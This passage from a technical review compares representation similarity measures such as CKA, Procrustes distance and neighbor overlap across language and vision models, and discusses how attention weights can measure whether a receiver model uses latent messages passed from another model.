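In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It states that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. In their main test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model overlapped with those in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the vision models.

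Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores, including the search for the best layers. For each measure, they correlated similarity to the vision models with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
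| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, whether measured by CKA or by neighbor overlap, but the evidence that the models' overall geometry becomes more alike with capability is much weaker. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

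*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration. When the lengths of shared links or neighbor distances also had to agree, the trend flattened for both measures.

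*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the global measure mostly repeats neighbor overlap with *k* = 1, because the shortest network always links each input to its nearest neighbor. The remaining shared links exceed chance, but the paper does not establish that they increase with model size.

Calibration also cannot correct for a small or unrepresentative set of inputs. Among 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbors of a car may be the only other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbors in larger collections and found that overlap at *k* = 10 between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. Pairs of same-type models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. When *k* grew in proportion to the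 collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions.

The choice of measure affects how large this disagreement looks. On a set of labeled photographs with long captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, while RSA reached 51% to 58%. Koepke and colleagues attribute the higher CKA figures to three large directions that account for 80% of the CKA weight and on which the two kinds of model agree best.

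It is less settled whether similarity still grows with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on tests closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are informative enough, even with calibrated neighbor overlap. Short captions may explain part of the disagreement, since they omit details that a stronger language model could represent. But Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, and both papers found much less similarity between vision and language models than between models of the same type. The evidence supports shared broad categories and some shared neighbors, but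 not convergence to a single representation.

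## Where CKA misleads, and how similarity measures perform in tests

Debiasing and permutation tests correct for having too few inputs, but CKA has other weaknesses that remain even with unlimited data, because they come from how the formula weights directions and rows. The CKA between a sender's and a receiver's states can be near 1 when the message is lost, or near 0 when it has arrived intact.

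### Large directions hide small ones

Suppose a sender's states vary along two directions. One reflects the topic of each question and has a squared singular value of 9, while the other holds the answer and has a squared singular value of 1. The receiver's states match the topic direction exactly, but their second direction, also with a squared singular value of 1, is unrelated to anything in the sender's states. Only the shared direction adds to the numerator of CKA, so the score is (9 × 9)/(9² + 1²) = 81/82, or 0.988, even though the answer is missing from the receiver's states.

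The opposite error occurs if the answer is in a low-variance direction that the models share and each model also has a high-variance direction of its own. A linear readout could recover the answer from either model, but CKA is only 1/82.

| Shared direction | Private direction in each model | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
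| 1 | 9 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general version of the second case. Adding strong noise in many directions to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to roughly √(*k*/*P*) or less, where *k* is the number of dimensions and *P* the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

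The individual canonical correlations reveal both errors. They are 1 and 0 in each row of the table, so the two representations share exactly one direction. Another check is to remove the largest direction from both representations and recompute CKA, which gives 0 in the first row.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed how much this matters in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted directions from the last layer's states, starting with those along which the states varied least, and trained a probe to classify sentence sentiment from what was left. They called the change detectable once the distance between the original and reduced states exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random starting values.

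| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA crossed the threshold, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

However, giving small directions more weight can make a measure worse at matching layers between models. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of one BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a second one that had different random starting values. PWCCA placed layer 7 of the second model farther away than any layer of the first, so the random starting values affected the measure more than large differences in depth did. CKA correctly placed the second model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the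 first model. They suggest that random starting values mostly add noise to unimportant directions. If so, CKA is good at matching layers because it gives small directions little weight, which also makes it bad at detecting a small message.

### A few rows can determine the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyzed what happens when some rows of a representation move together. They start with a centered representation *X*, leave a fraction ρ of its rows in place, and shift all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches:

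ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖*m*‖² / *E*) × √PR(*X*)

Here *m* is the average of the rows that stayed in place, and *E* is the average squared length of all the rows in *X*. Nearly all the variance in the altered version ends up along the line between the two groups, so CKA then depends only on how much of the original variance separates those groups.

The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centering, moving one row is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. In the earlier example of 200 perpendicular tokens, suppose a second message is a copy with its first token made 1,000 times longer. The formula gives 1/√199, so CKA is about 0.07, although the other 199 tokens are unchanged. If both messages had such a first token, CKA would be close to 1 whatever the other tokens were.

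Recomputing CKA without the longest rows reveals both errors. Neighbor overlap is also a useful check, because moving one row changes few of the other rows' nearest neighbors. Procrustes distance would not help much, since a very long row dominates it too.

Davari and colleagues also shifted all the states of one class in a classifier of small images, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted states fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labeled more than 90% of both sets correctly. In a test on artificial data, RBF CKA also dropped below 0.2 unless its kernel was very narrow.

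Whether such a shift matters to a receiver depends on the receiver's weights. Davari and colleagues point out that the shift doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. A trained adapter could learn such weights. But the shift might strongly affect a receiver with fixed weights, and then the low CKA would correctly indicate a difference that matters to that receiver.

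### Changing CKA without changing behavior

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce CKA scores of their choice. They started with an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate and trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while making the CKA between each pair of layers match a target. They adjusted the balance between these two goals whenever accuracy dropped too far.

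A network trained to raise CKA between all its layers reached 85.5% accuracy, and one trained to lower it reached 85.4%. Networks trained to produce layer-similarity heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot reached at least 85.3%. In the network with raised CKA, training had moved part of one class far from the other images. The training goals did not specify this change, but it is the kind that the formula describes.

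The experiment shows that networks can behave similarly with almost any pattern of CKA between layers. Because the optimizer was set up to produce these patterns, the result does not establish that ordinary training produces them. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to question CKA or earlier work that used it, and that many applications may never involve these transformations. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones, and suggest reporting Procrustes distance alongside CKA.

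A developer could create the same problem in latent communication by training an adapter to increase its CKA with the receiver's states. A high score would then show that the training had worked, but it would no longer be independent evidence of a successful transfer.

### Blocks of similar layers

In 2021, Thao Nguyen and colleagues used CKA to compare all pairs of layers in very deep or wide image classifiers. The heatmaps contained large square blocks, where long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another. These high scores could suggest that the layers all do much the same thing.

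All the layers in a block share one direction that accounts for most of the variance. This direction differs between networks that differ only in their random starting values. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced it to a small group of images. In one network, images with blue backgrounds had projections onto this direction that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In another network of the same design, images with white backgrounds had the unusually large projections. A plain blue picture activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

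Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest projections removed the blocks from all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. Having too few inputs cannot explain the blocks, because the researchers used the debiased estimate of HSIC.

CKA measured the geometry correctly, since these images did produce the largest activations, but that does not mean the layers treat most other images alike. The blocks are also unnecessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues eliminated them by penalizing the largest direction during training, and the network generalized no worse. Davari and colleagues removed them from wide networks by training them towards the CKA heatmap of a narrow one, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

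Language models may produce similar blocks because their first-token states have very large norms in the middle layers. A heatmap computed without that token would show whether the remaining states are also similar.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two nearly identical photographs usually produce similar states in the first layers of any network, even an untrained one. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA because they processed the same inputs rather than because they learned the same things. A permutation test doesn't detect this, because shuffling the rows destroys the similarity that comes from the inputs along with any that comes from learning.

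*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two pairs of image networks. One pair had random weights, made by adding large amounts of noise to a trained network. The other pair was a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on another dataset.

| Pair | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two randomized networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
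| Trained network and fine-tuned version | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The comparison used only 20 images, so finite-sample bias probably raised the uncorrected scores too. The correction works as follows:

1. Compute a Gram matrix *K*⁰ from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels of the images.
2. Find the multiple of *K*⁰ that best fits the Gram matrix of each representation, and subtract it.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the results, since a valid Gram matrix has none, and rescale what is left.
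4. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect. Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of input similarity barely improved the fit, especially in early layers. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the representations still doesn't change the corrected score.

In a larger test, the researchers compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted the pairs that scored above the range for randomized networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, either none or 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers randomized the weights. All of them did with the corrected version. In the last four blocks, at most 4% did with either version. The correction therefore helped mainly in early and middle layers, where states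 still resemble the inputs.

Davari and colleagues found the same problem without using a correction. The early layers of a normally trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network trained on random labels. But the three networks detected very different visual patterns, and linear classifiers trained on their states confirmed that the states were not equally useful. An untrained network given the same inputs is therefore a simple baseline for CKA, because it shows how high the score can be without learning.

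When a sender and a receiver read the same prompt, a researcher could compute *K*⁰ from the prompt's embeddings. But the correction can also remove content the sender was meant to pass on. If the sender's task is to relay a passage it has read, a successful message should preserve some of the similarity that comes from that passage.

### Equivalent networks with low CKA

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two networks can have a CKA close to 0 even when they compute the same function and linear maps convert each network's states exactly into the other's. Suppose both networks use the same two features, which are uncorrelated and vary equally across inputs. One network has *M* copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has the reverse. Each network divides the repeated feature's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so the extra copies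 don't affect the output.

Repeating a feature *M* times multiplies its weight in the Gram matrix by *M*. One Gram matrix then weights the two features *M* to 1, and the other weights them 1 to *M*:

CKA = (*M* × 1 + 1 × *M*) / (*M*² + 1) = 2*M* / (*M*² + 1)

The CKA score is 0.80 with two copies, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. CCA restricted to the two directions in use gives 1 in every case, as does a linear regression from one network to the other.

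Yamins and Nayebi repair CKA by first reducing each layer to a canonical form. They keep one copy of each distinct feature that the network uses, rescale it to length 1, and compute CKA from these features alone. If the reduced features contain no redundancy, the canonical CKA approaches 1 as the match between the two networks improves, and equals 1 when a linear map (plus a constant) relates them exactly both before and after a nonlinear step. Another version gives more weight to features that the next layer uses strongly relative to how hard they are to produce.

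The canonical form is hard to apply to latent messages. It requires a list of the distinct features and weights them equally, which discards differences in size that might matter to a receiver. In transformers, matching features can be identified under the theory inside the attention modules and multilayer perceptrons, but not in the running total that forms the hidden states. For a hidden-state message, a linear regression tested on held-out inputs is more practical to use alongside CKA.

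High scores are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA near 1 guarantees a close fit after the best rotation and rescaling:

squared error ≤ √(2*r*) × ‖*L*‖ × √(1 − CKA)

*L* is the Gram matrix of the second representation, and *r* is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling them to the same size. A linear regression must fit at least as well, since it can also rotate and rescale.

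The guarantee can be weak even when CKA is high. In the example with a CKA of 0.988, *r* is 2 and ‖*L*‖ is √82, so the bound is 2. The actual squared error is also 2, which is 20% of the total squared length of 10. An error that large can include the loss of the answer. High CKA is still good evidence that the large directions match. Yamins and Nayebi write that low CKA "by itself proves little".

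### Testing measures against behavior

These examples show that each measure can fail, but not how often it fails on real networks. Testing that requires pairs of representations whose true similarity is known from another source. Ding and colleagues used differences in behavior as that source. In each set of models or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference, then calculated the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and how much its accuracy differed from the reference's. A good measure should give larger distances when accuracy differs more.

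| What varied between representations | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Matching questions to answers, using a probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Sentiment, using a probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
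| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A seed is the number that sets a network's random starting values or the random choices made during training. CKA was best at tracking differences between layers, which supports using it to match layers. It was worst when directions were missing. Procrustes distance had the highest average, 0.58, because its score was never far below the best one. No measure did well on the last two tests, which Ding and colleagues published as a challenge for future work.

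The fourth row makes their earlier test of random starting values harder to interpret, because some differences between seeds affect behavior on unusual inputs. A measure that responds to seeds is therefore not always responding to noise.

### The ReSi benchmark

Ding and colleagues compared only a few measures. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of the benchmark's six tests use differences in predictions, as Ding and colleagues' tests did. For three others, the researchers trained groups of models differently, for instance on data with some wrong labels, and checked whether the measures gave higher similarity scores within groups than between them. The last test checks whether similarity decreases as layers get farther apart.

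The table gives the results for BERT on a sentiment dataset. The label, shortcut and augmentation tests use a score that reaches 1 when every pair from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. The other three use rank correlations.

| Test | CKA | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Track differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.35 (uniformity difference) |
| Track differences in individual outputs | 0.48 | 0.56 (rank similarity) |
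| Separate models trained with different shares of random labels | 0.59 | 0.99 (aligned cosine similarity) |
| Separate models that relied on a planted shortcut to different degrees | 0.38 | 0.64 (three neighbor-based measures) |
| Separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation | 0.61 | 0.62 (distance correlation) |
| Order layers by depth | 0.96 | 1.00 (PWCCA) |

No measure leads more than two of the six tests in this table, and those that lead one often do badly on others. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly, but its correlation with differences in outputs is −0.32. CKA ranked first across all the language models and tests, although it leads none of the tests in this table. It ranked eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The neighbor overlap described earlier, which the benchmark calls Jaccard similarity, was best for images. Procrustes distance was consistently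 in the top half.

For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, which works like CKA but uses distances between rows instead of inner products. They also found that preprocessing matters. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to the same total size. On the random-label test in the table, the rescaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version scored 0.86.

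The ranking is a limited guide to latent messages. All the models were classifiers, and apart from the layer-order test, the benchmark used only final hidden layers. It did not test KV caches or states passed from one model to another. The researchers also could not fully control what each model learned, so two models in the same group might work differently inside.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) judged similarity measures by another standard, whether they rate models from the same family as more similar than models from different families. Measures that allow fewer transformations separated the families better. The paper acknowledges that this standard rests on human intuition, since models from different families may converge.

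*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) extends CKA to several layers at once. The method turns each layer's Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another, with higher probabilities between similar inputs. It then multiplies the tables from several layers and computes CKA on the products. On the ReSi accuracy test for BERT, this raised the correlation from −0.06 to 0.43, above all 24 original measures. On the antonym test from Ding and colleagues, it reached 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the best earlier measure. However, it was worse than ordinary CKA at tracking BERT's individual outputs. The best choice of layers also depended on the test, so a researcher without a known answer to check against might choose badly. Khandait and Gerken agree that no measure, including theirs, performs well everywhere.

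Yamins and Nayebi predict that regularized linear regression should track behavior better than CKA among networks that have learned a hard task well. A 2024 study by Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi object that it included many networks with random weights. In the ReSi benchmark, where all the models had completed training, CKA still tracked BERT's outputs better than linear regression did, with a correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.02. This doesn't cleanly test the prediction either, because ReSi used unregularized regression, which can overfit when there are few inputs for each column.

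For language models, the evidence supports using CKA to rank comparisons, such as finding which layer of one model best matches a layer of another, when the inputs and processing are the same throughout. It does not support using a single high or low score to decide whether a particular message arrived.

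## Measuring how a receiver attends to transferred states

Dimensionality and similarity scores describe a message without regard to how the receiver processes it, whereas attention weights come from the receiver's own computation. When a message enters as extra entries in the receiver's KV cache, as in LatentMAS, each head that can access those entries divides its attention between the message and the receiver's own tokens. Researchers can record and summarize these weights.

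### Share, concentration and entropy

Suppose one head is updating one of the receiver's tokens and can attend to five positions:

| Position | Source | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | 0.60 |
| 2 | Message | 0.15 |
| 3 | Message | 0.05 |
| 4 | Receiver | 0.15 |
| 5 | Receiver | 0.05 |

The message's attention share is the sum of the weights on its positions, which is 0.80 here. This number means little without the length of the message, because three of five positions would get a share of 0.60 if attention were spread evenly. Under the same even spread, a 1,000-token message in front of a 50-token question would get a share of 0.95.

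Top-*k* concentration is the sum of the *k* largest weights. In the example, the top two weights sum to 0.75. A researcher can also count the positions needed to reach a fixed total, for example three positions to reach 90%.

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of all the weights, which is 1.18 in the example. As with effective rank, taking the exponential converts the entropy to a count, here 3.2 positions.

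Raw entropy is hard to compare between contexts of different lengths because its maximum is ln *N* for *N* positions. An entropy of 1.61 means even attention in a context of five positions, but in a context of 500 it means attention is as concentrated as an even split among five of them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, therefore divides the entropy by ln *N*. The normalized value is 1 for the five-position context, 0.26 for the 500-position context, and 0.73 for the head in the table.

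A drawback of normalized entropy is that it changes with context length even when the number of attended positions stays the same. A head that splits its attention evenly between two positions has a normalized entropy of 0.43 in a context of five positions and 0.11 in a context of 500. The exponential of the raw entropy is 2 in both contexts, which makes it better for counting positions, though the normalized version is better for judging how evenly a head uses the available context.

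The result also depends on when the heads are averaged. Li, Wu and colleagues average the weights over all the heads in a layer before computing entropy. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 0.69.

Low attention entropy also doesn't mean that a model attends to nearby tokens or is confident about the next token. In the same study, low-entropy tokens consistently placed a given share of their attention on fewer positions, but the distance to those positions depended on the definition of entropy. Across 97,995 tokens, attention entropy correlated at only −0.19 with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

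### Why the rank of the attention matrix can mislead

Stacking the weights for many tokens gives an attention matrix with one row per attending token. The effective rank of this matrix is an unreliable measure of how many dimensions the model uses to compare queries with keys, because a language model applies a causal mask. The mask sets the weight on every later token to zero, which can raise the rank sharply.

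For example, suppose the attention scores among five tokens are all equal. The score matrix has identical rows, so its rank is 1. After masking and normalization, the first row of the attention matrix is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second is (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), and the last has five entries of ⅕. This matrix has an algebraic rank of 5 and an effective rank of 3.7, although the scores do not distinguish between the tokens.

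*Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Pasqualetti and Guo, 2026) reports effective rank before and after masking and row normalization in small language models that replace softmax with a calculation suited to physical oscillators. Each score is 1 plus the inner product of two vectors with *d* entries, so the rank of the score matrix is at most *d* + 1. For *d* = 2, 4, 8 and 16, the effective rank of the scores was 2.3, 4.0, 5.8 and 9.6. After masking and row normalization, the effective rank of the attention matrices was around 40. In an ordinary transformer, the number of entries in the query and key vectors limits the rank of the scores in a similar way, and the exponential in softmax can raise the rank even before masking.

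Another of their experiments shows that limiting the two ranks affects prediction error differently. An ordinary softmax model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 8.67. Cutting its finished attention matrices to rank 3 raised perplexity to 49.7, while a model trained from the start with queries and keys of only two numbers per head had a perplexity of 9.41.

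For latent messages, a researcher can avoid the masking problem by using only the receiver's rows and the message's columns of the attention matrix. The message comes before all the receiver's tokens, so the mask removes nothing from this block, although softmax still affects its rank.

### Choosing which layers to send

Attention share has a practical use in deciding which parts of a cache to transmit. In the system that Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, describe, the sender reads a passage and the receiver gets only a question about it. Both are copies of one model or fine-tuned versions of the same base model. KVComm selects layers as follows:

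1. For each layer, compute the attention share of the passage, averaged over all heads and all tokens of the question. One calibration example is enough.
2. Rescale these averages so that the lowest layer scores 0 and the highest scores 1.
3. Compute a depth prior, exp(−(*l* − *L*/2)²/200), for layer *l* of *L*. It is highest in the middle of the model, where Shi and colleagues expected the most transferable content.
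4. Add the two scores with weights α and 1 − α, and send the layers with the highest totals.

The prior has little influence. For Qwen and Falcon models, α is 0.8, so in a 28-layer model the prior can separate two layers by at most 0.13 on the combined scale. For Llama models, α is 1, which removes the prior, so the Llama results test attention share alone.

The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The sender and receiver are copies of the same model.

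| Model | No message | 30% of layers, random | 30%, selected | 70%, random | 70%, selected | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Selection made a large difference for the smallest model at 30% and for Qwen at 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, random layers did better than selected ones at 70%, and for Qwen, sending 30% of the layers was worse than sending nothing. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, Shi and colleagues sent nine layers with different levels of attention, and the layers with more attention gave better results.

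This is better evidence than a map of attention weights, because the researchers changed what they sent and measured the effect on the answers. It supports using attention share to rank layers roughly. It doesn't show how much of a particular passage gets through, and an audit by Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found only partial transfer in KVComm. The ranking also depends on the task. When Shi and colleagues mixed questions from two datasets, performance fell the longer they waited to reselect the layers.

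### Attention between agents in HyLaT

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used attention after training to interpret communication between agents. In *HyLaT*, they trained agents to send each other six latent vectors, meant to carry their reasoning, followed by a short answer in text. The agents answer a question, exchange messages, and answer again.

For one example question, Mou and colleagues list the tokens that received the most attention at four points. In the first round, an agent producing its first latent vector attended mainly to words from the question and instructions. In the second round, it attended mainly to the other agent's latent vectors. When it wrote its final answer, it attended to both the other agent's text and its own latent vectors.

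Mou and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that information passes through the latent vectors, and warn that attention patterns are not causal explanations. The evidence is also limited because the lists rank entries without giving their weights, so readers cannot calculate an attention share, and the first entry in every list is the token that marks the beginning of the text. In a separate test, accuracy remained stable when random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 was added to the latent vectors. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the text answers, which the noise did not alter. An agent could therefore attend heavily to the latent vectors without depending much on their exact values, although the severity of the noise depends on the vectors' usual size.

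Mou and colleagues also examined the vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a centered matrix. They collected 180 latent vectors from the final round for each of five datasets. The first two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variance, and the vectors formed separate clusters by dataset. They conclude that the latent vectors encode the meaning of the task.

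The clusters show that the vectors differ systematically between datasets. However, the datasets differ in question format and answer options as well as subject, and any of these could produce clusters. The low dimensionality may also come mostly from pooling the five datasets, whose averages can differ along at most four directions. A 70.5% share for two directions means the participation ratio is at most about 4. Details that distinguish questions within a dataset could lie in the remaining 29.5%. Repeating the analysis within each dataset would remove the differences between their averages.

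### Attention sinks

The beginning-of-text token at the top of the HyLaT lists is probably an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive very high attention but contribute little meaning. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant.

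A sink inside a message inflates the message's attention share. If position 1 in the earlier table is a sink, a researcher can leave it out and rescale the other weights, which lowers the message's share from 0.80 to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. The message has two of the four remaining positions, so even attention would also give it 0.50. The message's attention above an even split therefore came entirely from the sink.

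This problem may affect KVComm, which places the sender's passage at the first positions and counts all of its tokens, so some layers may rank highly because they have strong sinks. A sink among the receiver's own tokens instead lowers the message's share of attention.

Su and colleagues describe a simple test for sinks that adds up the attention each token receives from all the others and flags tokens whose total is many times the average (1,000 times, in one example from earlier work). Every row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens. A factor of 1,000 therefore can't flag anything in a context of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and most latent messages would need a much lower factor. The test also measures only attention, so it could flag a token that is important.

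Correcting for the cause of sinks is harder than excluding them, because the cause varies between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in GPT-2 to a combination of components. Other models can lack any one of these components and still have sinks, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

### Weighting attention by the size of the values

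A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a position's effect depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds a vector of length 2 to the sum, twice as long as the one added by a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The paper also found that real tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors.

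*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring ‖α*f*(*x*)‖ instead of the weight α alone. Here *f*(*x*) is the vector that the head would add to the hidden state if it gave all its attention to that token, meaning the token's value after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a short vector for the sink and longer ones for the receiver's tokens:

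| Position | Source | Weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message (sink) | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Message | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Message | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Receiver | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Receiver | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The message's share is now 0.26/0.66, or 39%, compared with 80% by weight alone. The sink needs no special treatment, because its short vector already makes its product small.

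Norm-weighted attention is a better measure of how strongly each position affects a head's output. However, two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, even though each has a large norm-weighted score. A long vector could also be nearly the same for every message, and would then affect the output without transferring anything specific.

### What happens after attention

Even a large contribution to one head's output may not affect the answer, because later layers can cancel it or not use the directions it occupies. The attended position may also represent more than its own token, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other positions. One way to account for this mixing is to treat attention across all layers as a network and calculate how much can flow from each input token to the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports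 that this agrees better than raw attention with tests that remove tokens, and that methods combining attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, generally outperform attention alone.

A model can also attend to the right token and still lack the information it needs. Pasqualetti and Guo trained small models to match verbs to subjects in sentences with a distracting noun, such as "The keys on the table are". In the oscillator models, the verb's attention to the subject exceeded its attention to the distractor by 0.12 when the answer was correct and by 0.19 when it was wrong. Nearly all the errors involved "fish" or "deer", which have the same form in the singular and the plural, so attending to the subject could not determine which verb form was correct.

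### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance across a range of language tasks. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions, so the original weights could not be the only explanation.

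Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests:

- replace the learned weights with uniform ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all;
- train the model with several random seeds, to see how much the weights vary normally;
- put fixed attention weights from one model into a simpler model, to see whether they help it;
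- train a whole model to find alternative weights, instead of changing the weights of a finished one.

They could still find alternative weights that preserved the predictions, but these did poorly when transferred to the simpler model. The learned weights therefore held useful information about the task that the alternatives lacked. A later paper on predicting which laws apply to a court case, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), summarizes their position as saying that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation.

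The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expected no early resolution of this disagreement, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns that attention maps can show plausible linguistic relations that the model's computation does not use. Most of the early experiments used classifiers, but the 2026 intervention study extends them to models that generate text. It first verifies that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then tests whether behavior changes in the predicted direction.

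Both sides' results are compatible with using attention weights as limited evidence about latent messages. The weights are part of the computation, but a high share of attention on a message doesn't establish that the answer depends on it. Very low attention is more informative when the message enters only as extra cache positions, because the receiver has no other access to it. If every head in every layer gave those positions a weight of zero, changing the message could not change the answer. Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so showing that a message has little effect also requires checking that its value vectors are not unusually long.

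## What dimensionality and similarity imply about content

Similarity scores have an exact connection to content, but only as an average over many possible variables. Harvey and colleagues derived this connection by comparing what linear readouts recover from two representations. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a representation's columns, as in CCA. Its target is the variable it should recover, such as one that equals 1 for passages that mention a date and −1 for all others.

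### Average agreement between linear readouts

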